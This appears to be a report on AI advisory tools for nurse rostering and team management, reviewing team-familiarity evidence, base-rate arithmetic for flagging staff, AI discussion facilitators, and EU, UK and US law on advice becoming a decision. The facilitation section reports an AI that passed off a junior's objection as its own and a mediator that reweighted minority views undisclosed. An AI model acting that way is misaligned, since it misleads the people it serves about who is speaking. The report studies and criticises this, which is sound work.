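A later field test, *Re-pairing to Repair* (Antone, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2021), was more encouraging. The model chose the "best" and "worst" pairs for joint tasks in four crews, and the researchers alternated the two arrangements during each 45-day mission. Crew members were more likely to report good relationships in the "best" periods, so the model could to some extent tell better pairings from worse ones. But the test did not compare the model's choices with an experienced scheduler's, and a hospital would need that comparison. *Exploring team dynamics and performance in extended space missions using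 agent-based modeling* (Pena and Chen, 2025) is further from real crews. It simulated a 500-day mission to Mars, and its results depend on the psychological theories built into the simulation.

The best evidence on team composition comes from operating theatres and requires no personality data. In *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,374 operations at an American hospital. Operations were shorter when the surgeon had worked more often with the scrub nurse, who assists in the sterile area. One standard deviation more shared experience between them saved 1.9 to 3.7 minutes. Shared experience between the scrub nurse and the other main theatre nurse made no significant difference.

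*Operating room organization and surgical performance*, a systematic review, also links stable teams with shorter operations, and five of the studies it covers found fewer complications. In a study of 8,546 operations, complications fell markedly over a surgeon and assistant's first 15 operations together. Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"*, point out that such a study can't prove causation. A manager might, for example, keep good pairs together and break up bad ones. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues adjusted for how nurse managers assign staff, but their estimate still depends on assumptions about what influences what.

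A ward tool could use the same kind of record to tell the manager that three of the four nurses on a proposed night team have never worked together. She can check this in the roster, and it casts no doubt on anyone's character. She might still choose that team, since nurses can only become familiar with new colleagues by working with them.

### Monitoring how a group works

In *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, Basner, Rennie and colleagues (2026) gave wrist devices to 25 people in two successive winter crews at an Antarctic research station. Each device could record once a minute which other devices were within Bluetooth range. In the 2016 crew, the closest pair spent 36.2 per cent of their shared waking time near each other and the most distant pair 8.7 per cent. One person was alone 61 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent.

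Basner and colleagues suggest using such data to notice when someone is withdrawing from the crew. The data show who is alone, but not why. A cook and an engineer may meet different numbers of people because of their jobs, and a device with an indoor range of 10 to 20 metres can't distinguish a friendly talk from a quarrel. Two of the 12 people in the 2016 crew stopped wearing the device after four months, although the researchers call the method unobtrusive. If people who withdraw from their colleagues also take off the device, the tool will have no data on the people it is meant to identify.

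In *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals analyse medical records, staff surveys and recordings of conversations to learn about a team's culture and its members' preferences. They acknowledge that little empirical evidence supports this, and they would postpone work on relationships because of the ethical and privacy problems.

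A concrete example is TeamVision, a system that records speech, positions and interactions while nursing students practise on simulated patients. The team then discusses the results in a debriefing. Across 56 teams with 221 students, students and teachers rated the system useful and trustworthy, but these ratings do not measure whether the teams worked better. The debriefing let students help interpret their own data. For example, a student could explain that she had stood apart from the others because she was fetching equipment. On the ward, a team could likewise see a monthly chart of its handovers before anyone else did.

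### Flagging individuals

Suppose that 2 of the 40 people on a larger ward are truly in difficulty. The tool catches 80 per cent of people in difficulty and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. On average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In difficulty | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not in difficulty | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| Total | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

Only 1.6 of the 5.4 flags, or about 30 per cent, are right. The tool is usually right about any one person, but 38 people could be flagged wrongly and only two could be flagged correctly. In the earlier example, nearly half of the flags on pairs of nurses were right with the same error rates, because about a tenth of those pairs were strained. Here the share of people in difficulty, called the base rate, is only a twentieth.

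Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows how good a tool must be to overcome a low base rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a flag for someone with the problem divided by the chance of a flag for someone without it. In the example it is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. If the base rate is π and the share of flags that should be right is α, then the tool needs

likelihood ratio ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π].

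With a base rate of 5 per cent, half of a tool's flags will be right if it flags true cases at 19 times the rate it flags other people. For nine in ten to be right, that ratio must be 171. Pollanen estimates that the tools American courts use to predict violent reoffending reach ratios of about 2 to 6. Recalibrating a tool's probabilities doesn't raise the ratio enough, because it leaves the ranking of people unchanged.

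The flags are still useful for deciding whom to talk to. If the manager spoke to everyone the tool flagged, she would on average find 1.6 people in difficulty, whereas the same number of conversations with people chosen at random would find about 0.3. Whether she should do more depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when a flag is right and *H* the harm of acting when it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if

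0.30 × *B* > 0.70 × *H*,

so the benefit must be more than about 2.4 times the harm. A private question about how someone is coping easily meets this condition. Reassigning her probably does not, because it could cost her pay and standing, and may not help even if she is in difficulty. Discipline has no place here, since a flag about difficulty is not evidence that she did anything wrong.

A conversation can provide much better evidence than the flag. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in difficulty say so when the manager asks, and so do 5 per cent of the others. If a flagged nurse says that she is struggling, the chance that she is in difficulty rises from 30 per cent to about 85 per cent. If she says that she is fine, it falls to about 12 per cent. The manager should accept that answer but let her know she can raise the subject later. The manager should also remember that the tool can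 miss people. If its chances of catching each of the two people in difficulty are independent, it will miss at least one of them 36 per cent of the time.

Real tools have the same problems. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting burnout in radiology nurses*, built a model from nurses' own answers about effort, overcommitment, working hours, stress and care for older relatives. In a first test on 67 nurses from the original sample, about 95 per cent of the nurses it flagged were burnt out. In a later test on 234 other nurses, the figure was about 62 per cent, which works out as 50 correct flags and 31 false ones, with 18 burnt-out nurses missed.

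Part of the model's success in the later test came from the high base rate, since 29 per cent of those nurses had burnout. If the base rate were 5 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, only 17 per cent of the nurses it flagged would have burnout. The base rate varies widely with the sample and the definition of burnout. In *Identifying Key Predictors and Developing a Machine Learning Model for Nurse Burnout* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 75.7 per cent of nurses had burnout, so a program that flagged everyone would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

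In Guo and colleagues' original sample, burnt-out nurses worked longer hours than other nurses, but in the later sample they worked shorter hours, averaging 42 a week against 47. A sign of burnout in one hospital may therefore indicate the opposite in another, which should worry anyone buying such a tool. The nurses also answered as volunteers in a study, and might well answer differently if their manager would see the result. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on the model's flags prevents burnout.

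Some police departments have for years used systems that flag their own officers. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) describes systems that use dispatches, arrests, traffic stops and personnel records to predict which officers will be involved in an incident such as unjustified force. A flag can lead to counselling, training or changed duties. In the evaluation that *Aequitas* (2018) reports, 28 of the 100 officers ranked highest by one such system went on to have an incident, which is close to the invented ward's 30 per cent. A flag with that accuracy is a reasonable basis for offering training but a poor one for changing someone's duties.

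A flag may also do little good even when the tool ranks people well. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data from a system that predicts which pupils will fail to finish high school on time. About 97 per cent of pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those it labelled high-risk. To estimate the effect of the labels, the researchers compared pupils just above and below the threshold for a label. Being in a higher-risk category may have raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 per cent, but the plausible effects ranged from a 2 per cent drop to a 12 per cent rise.

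Perdomo and colleagues also found that schools and districts could be chosen for help just as effectively by their general circumstances, without scoring individual pupils. Five schools accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The finding depends on the sharp differences between the state's districts, and the researchers warn against assuming it holds elsewhere. A hospital could check whether burnout varies more between wards than within them. If it does, adding staff to the worst ward may help more than identifying individual nurses who are burnt out.

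### Facilitating discussion

An AI can facilitate a discussion without predicting anything about the members. In *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025) observe that after more than 25 years of research, few systems that recommend things such as films to groups are used in practice. They argue that an AI should help members talk to each other, and should not judge which options deserve the group's attention. It could summarise the discussion or notice that someone has not had a say. Other researchers have tested parts of this proposal.

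The strongest results come from the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts a statement of a group's common ground from its members' written opinions, then revises it in response to their criticisms. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it did better than human mediators at helping people find common ground, and that groups ended up less divided than they began. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts tended to give minority views more weight. That may be right if the minority has the better reasons, but members should be told, because they might otherwise take the statement for a neutral summary. The discussions were about public questions, and the participants did not have to work together afterwards, so the results may not apply to working teams.

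Facilitation can fail when it hides who is speaking. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test in 24 groups of an AI that presented a junior member's private objection as its own. Juniors took part more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages from an AI, so the juniors saw their own views ignored. According to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), only the juniors knew that the private channel existed, so the seniors had no reason to suspect that a message came from a colleague. An AI that made only its own counterarguments left juniors less isolated and more satisfied.

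An AI also can't bring out a disagreement that the group doesn't contain. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people reflected on a policy with an AI before discussing it in groups of three. On federal funding for public broadcasting, 53 per cent of the groups had no members with opposing views. A ward meeting about night shifts would have the same problem if no night staff could attend.

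### Harms to members of a group

A label can outlast the reason for it. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who thinks her Wisconsin schools probably saw her as high-risk, said of the state's system, "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." The comparison of pupils near the threshold suggests that the label did not greatly reduce graduation on average, but it can't show how teachers treated particular pupils. On a ward, a nurse works with the same people for years, and a manager who has read that she is "difficult" can't easily forget it when the flag disappears.

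Surveillance makes people less candid, as when employees in the Google study moved sensitive conversations to places the agent couldn't access. It can also make the flags less accurate. Pollanen shows that members of a more heavily monitored group collect more recorded "risk factors" even when nothing is wrong, so a smaller share of the flags on them are correct. Suppose the hospital records every minor incident on one ward, and this raises the false-positive rate there from 10 to 20 per cent. If the base rate is 5 per cent and the tool still catches 80 per cent of real cases, the share of flags that are correct falls from 30 to 17 per cent.

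Data from one member can reveal information about another. Crew members in the Houston habitat answered the question "Who makes tasks difficult to complete?", so each person's answers were also data about the other three. A nurse who refuses to answer such a survey will still appear in her colleagues' answers. Averages can also reveal one person's score. If five nurses have an average strain score of 3.0 and the average falls to 2.5 when one leaves, anyone can work out that her score was 5, as long as the others' scores have not changed.

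What is good for the group may also be bad for one of its members. *Performance, Knowledge Acquisition and Satisfaction in Self-selected Groups* (2024) reports a classroom experiment in which students who chose their own groups scored 5.1 percentage points lower on group projects than students in random groups, but 3.3 points higher on individual exams. They were also more satisfied. A tool designed only to improve projects would choose random groups, and students would learn less. When two people don't get on, the space-crew researchers suggest giving them tasks with a third person whom both like. That may well work, but on a ward the same good-natured nurse could end up on every difficult shift, and the team's improved score would not reflect the strain on her.

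### Are managers any better without a tool?

Managers already make judgements of this kind, and they seldom write down their reasons. Participants in the experiment by Gomez-Zara and colleagues chose teammates of another gender less often than chance would predict, and professionals in hiring experiments followed their own preferences with or without an AI. Pollanen points out that the arithmetic of base rates also applies to human judgements. Nobody will calculate the error rate of a manager who privately decides that five of her 40 staff are "struggling", though she may be wrong about most of them.

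An imperfect tool can therefore be an improvement. The police system in *Aequitas* had a 40 per cent lower false-positive rate than the early-warning system it replaced, and found 10 to 15 per cent more of the officers who went on to have an incident. But this comparison with older software does not show that the new system was better than supervisors who knew the officers.

The argument is a good reason to test managers as well as tools, but a weaker reason to let a tool judge people. A biased manager affects one ward, while a hospital that uses the same tool everywhere repeats its mistakes on every ward. The tool also doesn't remove the manager's bias, since she still chooses which flags to act on. It may do more good by describing her own decisions. For example, it could show her that the same four nurses have worked most weekends since spring, a pattern she may not have noticed and can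 correct without assessing anyone's personality.

### Where advice becomes a verdict

The evidence supports outputs that give the decider a question to investigate, but not outputs she could act on without investigating, because tools are wrong too often about individuals and pairs. A tool can produce either kind of output from the same records.

| Verdict | Advice from the same records |
|---|---|
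| "These two nurses have a strained relationship." | A question: "These two have not swapped a shift since March. Do you know why?" |
| "Keep these two apart." | Options: one roster that keeps them together and one that doesn't, with the lost preferences and gaps in cover under each |
| "This nurse is at high risk of burnout." | A group-level pattern: "Overtime on the ward has doubled since May." |
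| "This nurse is disengaged." | A question to a meeting: "Would anyone who hasn't spoken like to add something?" |

Hsu and colleagues likewise want AI recommendations about teams to start a dialogue, with health professionals free to reject them. Careful wording is not enough, because "Would you like to check on this nurse?" still singles her out, and unless the tool gives a reason, the manager has nothing to verify. If it adds that the nurse has worked six nights in a row, the manager can confirm that in the roster and ask about it. The manager can also change the roster for that reason alone, whether or not the nurse is burnt out.

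A list of options can also hide a judgement about people. If every roster keeps two nurses apart, the manager may never realise that the tool has assessed their relationship. The participants who chose from an adjusted list also didn't know that an algorithm was steering them. The tool should show which assumptions about people it has used and offer at least one roster made without them.

Group-level patterns are not safe to report when the group is small. A report that morale is low on the night team reveals a good deal about each member if the team has three people, and much less if it has 20. The hospital could set a minimum team size for such reports and withhold any that would let a reader work out one member's score by comparing two months' results.

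A harder case is an emergency, such as when a nurse's messages suggest that she may harm herself. The benefit of reaching her in time is so large that the manager should speak to her at once, even if only one such flag in 20 is right. The formula supports a quick, private offer of help, but not a note on her personnel file, which would do her the same harm whether the flag was right or wrong.

Finally, a tool might become accurate enough for a manager to act on its flags before having all the facts. If trials on similar wards showed that nine in ten flags were right, the manager could reasonably lighten a flagged nurse's workload, unless the nurse objected. If 5 per cent of staff were in difficulty and the tool caught 80 per cent of them, that accuracy would require fewer than one false flag for every 200 people who were not in difficulty. None of the tools described here comes close, and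 the hospital would have to repeat the trials as its staff changed. Even then, the tool would have predicted only that the nurse needed help, so a manager who wanted to discipline her would still need evidence of something she had done.

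## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

Under EU law, a court can treat a tool's output as the decision if the person using the tool nearly always does what it suggests. This can apply even when that person always makes the final choice, which is the reason employers often give for calling a tool advisory.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that this right can apply to at least some advisory tools, although the word "solely" seems to exempt them all.

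### From a credit score to a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what it was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

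The court went through three conditions, all of which must hold for Article 22 to apply:

1. *There is a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble mentions measures that significantly affect a person. The court concluded that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone.
2. *It rests solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
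3. *It has legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Advice can count as a decision mainly because the law gives "decision" a broad meaning. When a score itself counts as the decision, a bank clerk who later acts on it does not make that decision any less automated.

The court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning, and the bank would not have the information to explain it. A company could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work in two.

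Under the judgment, Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

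The outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could therefore count as a decision when one client uses it and only as information when another does.

### The ward tool under Article 22

Suppose the ward tool flags 40 of the 435 pairs of nurses over a year. If the manager separates 38 of those 40, that resembles the finding about the banks, but if she separates only 12, it does not. The finding in SCHUFA was about what followed a bad score, so the relevant figure is the share of flags that lead to a separation. Overall agreement would be misleading, because a manager who separated nobody would still agree with the tool about the 395 pairs it had not flagged, or 91 per cent.

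Even 38 out of 40 would not prove that she left the decisions to the tool, since she might have checked each flag and found it correct. The judgment sets no percentage. What she does with a flag also matters. Taking a nurse off well-paid night shifts could well count as a significant effect, but privately asking the nurse how she is coping almost certainly would not.

The hospital could argue that SCHUFA involved three parties, while here the same organisation runs the tool and makes the decision. That weakens the argument about splitting the work, but the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on that argument. The same gap can also arise inside a hospital, because the manager in the example cannot see the records behind a flag, and the supplier that set the threshold may plead trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did.

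If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would struggle to find an exception. It made rosters before it had the tool, so the tool is hardly necessary for the nurses' contracts. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. Sick-leave records are also health data, for which Article 22 requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital's realistic option is to make sure the manager actually makes the decision.

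Even if Article 22 does not apply, the hospital must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. It must have a lawful basis for all processing of personal data, and the data must be accurate and limited to what the purpose requires. If the hospital collected sick-leave records to pay its nurses, it would also have to justify reusing them to estimate who gets on with whom.

### How later rulings tell real review from token review

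The closest case to the ward tool comes from Austria, whose public employment service developed a system that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its advisers use the estimate when discussing what support to offer a jobseeker. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, ruled on the system two weeks after SCHUFA, in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023). It overturned a lower court's judgment and called for a fresh review, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). In September 2025 the lower court found the system lawful because the advisers kept full authority to decide.

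PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers had to discuss the estimate with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and explain their reasoning, and that each office had an ombudsman for complaints. A hospital could copy these useful safeguards, but giving people authority to depart from a score doesn't show that they do. The SCHUFA ruling depended on what banks did with the scores, which is harder to fake than a procedure.

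Workers had already won a similar argument in the Netherlands. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Article 22 covered Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

Timing can also reveal that no human was involved in a decision. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's application and rejected it about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement in the rejection and restricted the credit agency's use of that customer's data. A log showing that a manager dealt with forty flags in ten minutes would also be weak evidence of human review.

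The Court of Justice also held in February 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case, later found that the company had broken the law by not explaining which factors produced one consumer's score of 85.96 per cent (PPC Land, *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*). Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes from SCHUFA and national rulings that organisations need explainable AI to meet their duties. On the ward, this would let a nurse ask which shift swaps had counted against her.

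### The AI Act: purpose instead of influence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists uses that it treats as high-risk, and a tool's classification depends on what its supplier intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a button for the manager to approve each proposal.

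For employment, the list includes recruitment tools and those that support decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of work. It also covers tools that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and tools that monitor or evaluate workers. The draft says that behaviour may include "patterns of interaction with colleagues", which describes the ward tool's flags almost exactly. The other functions of such a tool could fall on either side of the line:

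| What the tool does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes rosters from qualifications and stated availability only | Outside the list |
| Proposes rosters using punctuality or how often nurses decline shifts | High-risk |
| Flags strained pairs to the manager | High-risk |
| Warns a nurse alone, to support her in her work | Outside the list, if nobody else at the hospital sees it and it does not press her to produce more |
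| Compiles attendance records that staff entered, without scores or flags | On the list but exempt |

The second row follows an example in the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of practical guidance. In that example, a scheduling system ranks workers by punctuality, refused shifts and ratings, and automatically gives the best performers the most important shifts. The ward tool is still on the list even though it only proposes shifts.

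The last row depends on an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. A supplier can claim it if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment. Under the draft's strict reading of "prepares", finding the relevant rules for an official counts as preparation, but recommending an outcome in a particular case does not. Most advice to a decision-maker therefore does not qualify as preparation.

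A supplier also loses the exemption whenever the system profiles people, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 6*. Estimating that two nurses avoid each other is profiling because it evaluates their behaviour. Rewording the flag as a question would probably not restore the exemption, because the tool would still have picked out the pair by assessing how they behave. A chart showing that overtime on the ward has doubled is not profiling, because it evaluates no individual.

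The supplier first judges whether its system is exempt. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask for the documents. The draft tries to prevent evasion by treating linked modules as one system when their joint output influences a decision about someone. For example, a supplier could not sell the module that computes "strain" separately from the one that drafts the roster and claim that neither advises on anyone.

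In education, the high-risk list covers tools for admitting students, evaluating what they have learned, assessing what level of education suits them and detecting cheating in tests. It probably doesn't cover a program that forms project groups from timetables, but it probably does cover a warning system that uses pupils' results to decide what teaching they get next, even if a teacher makes the final choice.

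### What a high-risk label requires

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. The supplier must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system's performance and keep its logs, and an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. On the ward, a manager with authority to reject flags but no time to examine them would arguably lack the support the article requires.

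### Emotions and social scores

The Act bans some systems outright, including those that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that listened to handovers and judged from nurses' voices who was angry would normally be illegal, and so would one that scored nursing students' stress from their faces during a simulation. A system that only counted how often each student spoke would not infer an emotion.

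The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and the way people type. A program that searched the wording of nurses' messages for hostility would fall outside the ban, though it would still be high-risk if it evaluated their behaviour. This distinction seems weak for the nurses, who may mind having their messages searched as much as having their faces or voices analysed. The ban also has incidental gaps. CDT's *EU AI Act Explainer Pt 4 AI at Work* (2025) notes that staff at a sports stadium could lawfully be subject to emotion recognition aimed mainly at controlling the crowd.

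The Act also bans some social scoring, which means scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. CDT explains that whether a score is banned depends on the case, and that one test is whether it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A hospital that used a nurse's strain score to decide whether she got staff housing would be taking a serious legal risk.

### What applies in December 2026

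The bans on inferring emotions and on social scoring have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, including employment and education, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not yet bind the hospital or its supplier.

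If a supplier put a model on the market before the starting date, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. This would hold even for a new copy bought in 2028, as long as the design was the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. But a private hospital could use an unchanged tool indefinitely without coming under Article 26, although the GDPR and the bans would still apply.

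Two other changes took effect in July 2026. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation also lets organisations process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions and only where other data would not be enough. A director of nursing could use such data to check whether the tool flags some ethnic groups more often than others.

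### Human review for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, goes further for people who get their work through apps. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of other important decisions that software takes or supports, and have a person review them. The platform must reply within two weeks. It must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects of its systems at least every two years.

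The directive also protects the overseers. They must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for using that authority. This protection reduces the personal risk of ignoring a warning, which training cannot do. The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data come from a face or a voice.

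Most hospitals are not platforms, so the directive would not cover the ward's permanent nurses. It might cover temporary nurses who book shifts through an app, and they could then have stronger rights over automated advice than their permanent colleagues.

According to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and Hungary had taken no steps when CMS wrote. In August 2026, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft but expected its main provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

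### Britain and the American states

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since rewritten it. American states differ on how much influence an output must have before the law covers it.

| Law | When it covers an AI's output | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to object, human intervention | In force since February 2026 |
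| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, records, human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice, access, a right to opt out or appeal | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | An employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or discipline | Notice, and no discriminatory effects | In force since January 2026 |

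The British act now allows most automated decisions if the safeguards are in place, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, including health records. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. This requirement could lead to a result like SCHUFA's, though that judgment does not bind British courts.

Colorado's law replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains the "materially influence" test and warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start. The state's attorney general must also finish the rules before the law can start, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The law entitles people to extra information after an "adverse outcome", which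 includes materially worse pay. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to review tools for hiring, promotion, pay and performance management. A flag that cost a nurse her night-shift pay might be covered even if the manager had considered it carefully.

California's regulations, by contrast, do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would not cover the tool if the manager talks to both nurses, but they probably would if the manager has only 15 seconds for each flag. This test rewards employers for real review, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate how much they review. Employers have less to gain from exaggerating under Colorado's test, because an output can influence a decision even when a person has reviewed that decision properly.

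### Does it help to require a human?

The legal scholar Ben Green made the best-known criticism of such laws in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can point to the human as the safeguard. The experiments on biased hiring advice support his first claim. His second helps explain how an operator ends up in a moral crumple zone, since the person whose oversight reassures the public can also be blamed when the system fails.

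Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price added in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. A person might be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat someone with respect or take the blame, and these jobs need different skills and powers. This partly answers Green. A nurse may want a manager to hear her side before she loses her night shifts, and being heard has value even if it does not make the decisions more accurate. But a manager who listens to her will not necessarily catch the tool's mistakes.

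Defenders of mandated oversight can reply that newer laws require more than a human presence. Article 26 and the Platform Work Directive require competence and authority, and California's regulations require the person to analyse other evidence. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who often rejected wrong scores, had competence, authority and other evidence. The reply is partly right, but an organisation can satisfy most of these requirements with job descriptions and training certificates. Competence and authority also don't guarantee effective oversight, since the physicians who failed to report a failing AI were competent and free to reject its advice.

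Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. None of the laws described here clearly requires an employer to measure how often its overseers catch bad advice. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that oversight be effective, but for employment tools the supplier checks its own compliance. Lawmakers could close this gap by asking for test results, much as EASA asks for evidence about machine learning in aircraft.

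Such a rule would be harder to meet on a ward than in a cockpit. The hospital can plant wrong staffing forecasts in a trial and count how many the manager corrects. Testing flags about relationships this way is harder, because the hospital seldom knows which ones are wrong. If an employer can't test whether anyone would notice a bad flag, the law should not accept human review as the reason for allowing such flags.

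## How can the AI's role be written down, tested and revised?

A hospital can't test whether its manager would notice a bad flag until it has decided what the tool may send her and what she must do with it. Utah has written such rules for an AI with more power than the ward tool. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows a company to use an AI to renew prescriptions, but only for medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time and without changing the treatment. The company must log every decision point and tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and either the company or the state can end the agreement at any time.

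### A role statement for the ward

The ward tool only gives advice, so its rules, which fit on one page, have to cover the manager's role as closely as the tool's.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the manager plan safe, fair rosters and notice problems worth asking about. Nobody may use the output for pay, appraisal or discipline. |
| Records it may read | Rosters and shift swaps, which the manager can already see. |
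| Permitted outputs | Warnings of understaffed shifts. Alternative rosters, at least one of them made without assumptions about relationships. Monthly patterns for teams of ten or more. At most five questions a week about pairs of nurses, each listing the shifts behind it. |
| Who sees them | The manager, or her deputy when she is away. A nurse may see any question about herself. The director of nursing sees totals only. |
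| Who decides | The manager. A proposal has no effect until she approves it, however long it waits. She has no duty to act on a question. |
| Evidence she must consult | She records her own view of a pair before opening a question about them. Before changing anyone's shifts because of it, she checks the listed shifts and speaks to each nurse separately. |
| How a nurse can contest | She may correct a record or add an explanation at any time. The manager must tell her if a question played a part in changing her shifts. She can then ask a senior nurse from another ward to review the change and reverse it. |
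| What the hospital logs | The question, the records behind it, the software version, the manager's earlier view, what she checked, her decision and reasons, and any objection. A grievance panel may read the log. |
| Who can switch it off | The manager can stop questions about pairs on her ward at once. The director can stop the whole tool, and only she can change these rules. The permission lapses after six months unless she renews it. |

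Having the manager record her view before she sees the program's questions works only if the request doesn't reveal which pairs the program has flagged. If the program requests her view of five pairs and then shows a question about all five, she will soon treat the request itself as a flag. It could instead request her view of ten pairs, including five picked at random from the rest of the ward.

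The right to contest a decision is hard to use because a nurse can't prove that she gets on with a colleague the way she could prove that she had started an evening course. The reviewer should therefore ask the manager what she learned apart from the tool's question, and restore the shifts if she learned nothing else. A year without objections would not show that the decisions were fair, since the nurses may not know they can object. The hospital could ask a few of them whether they know.

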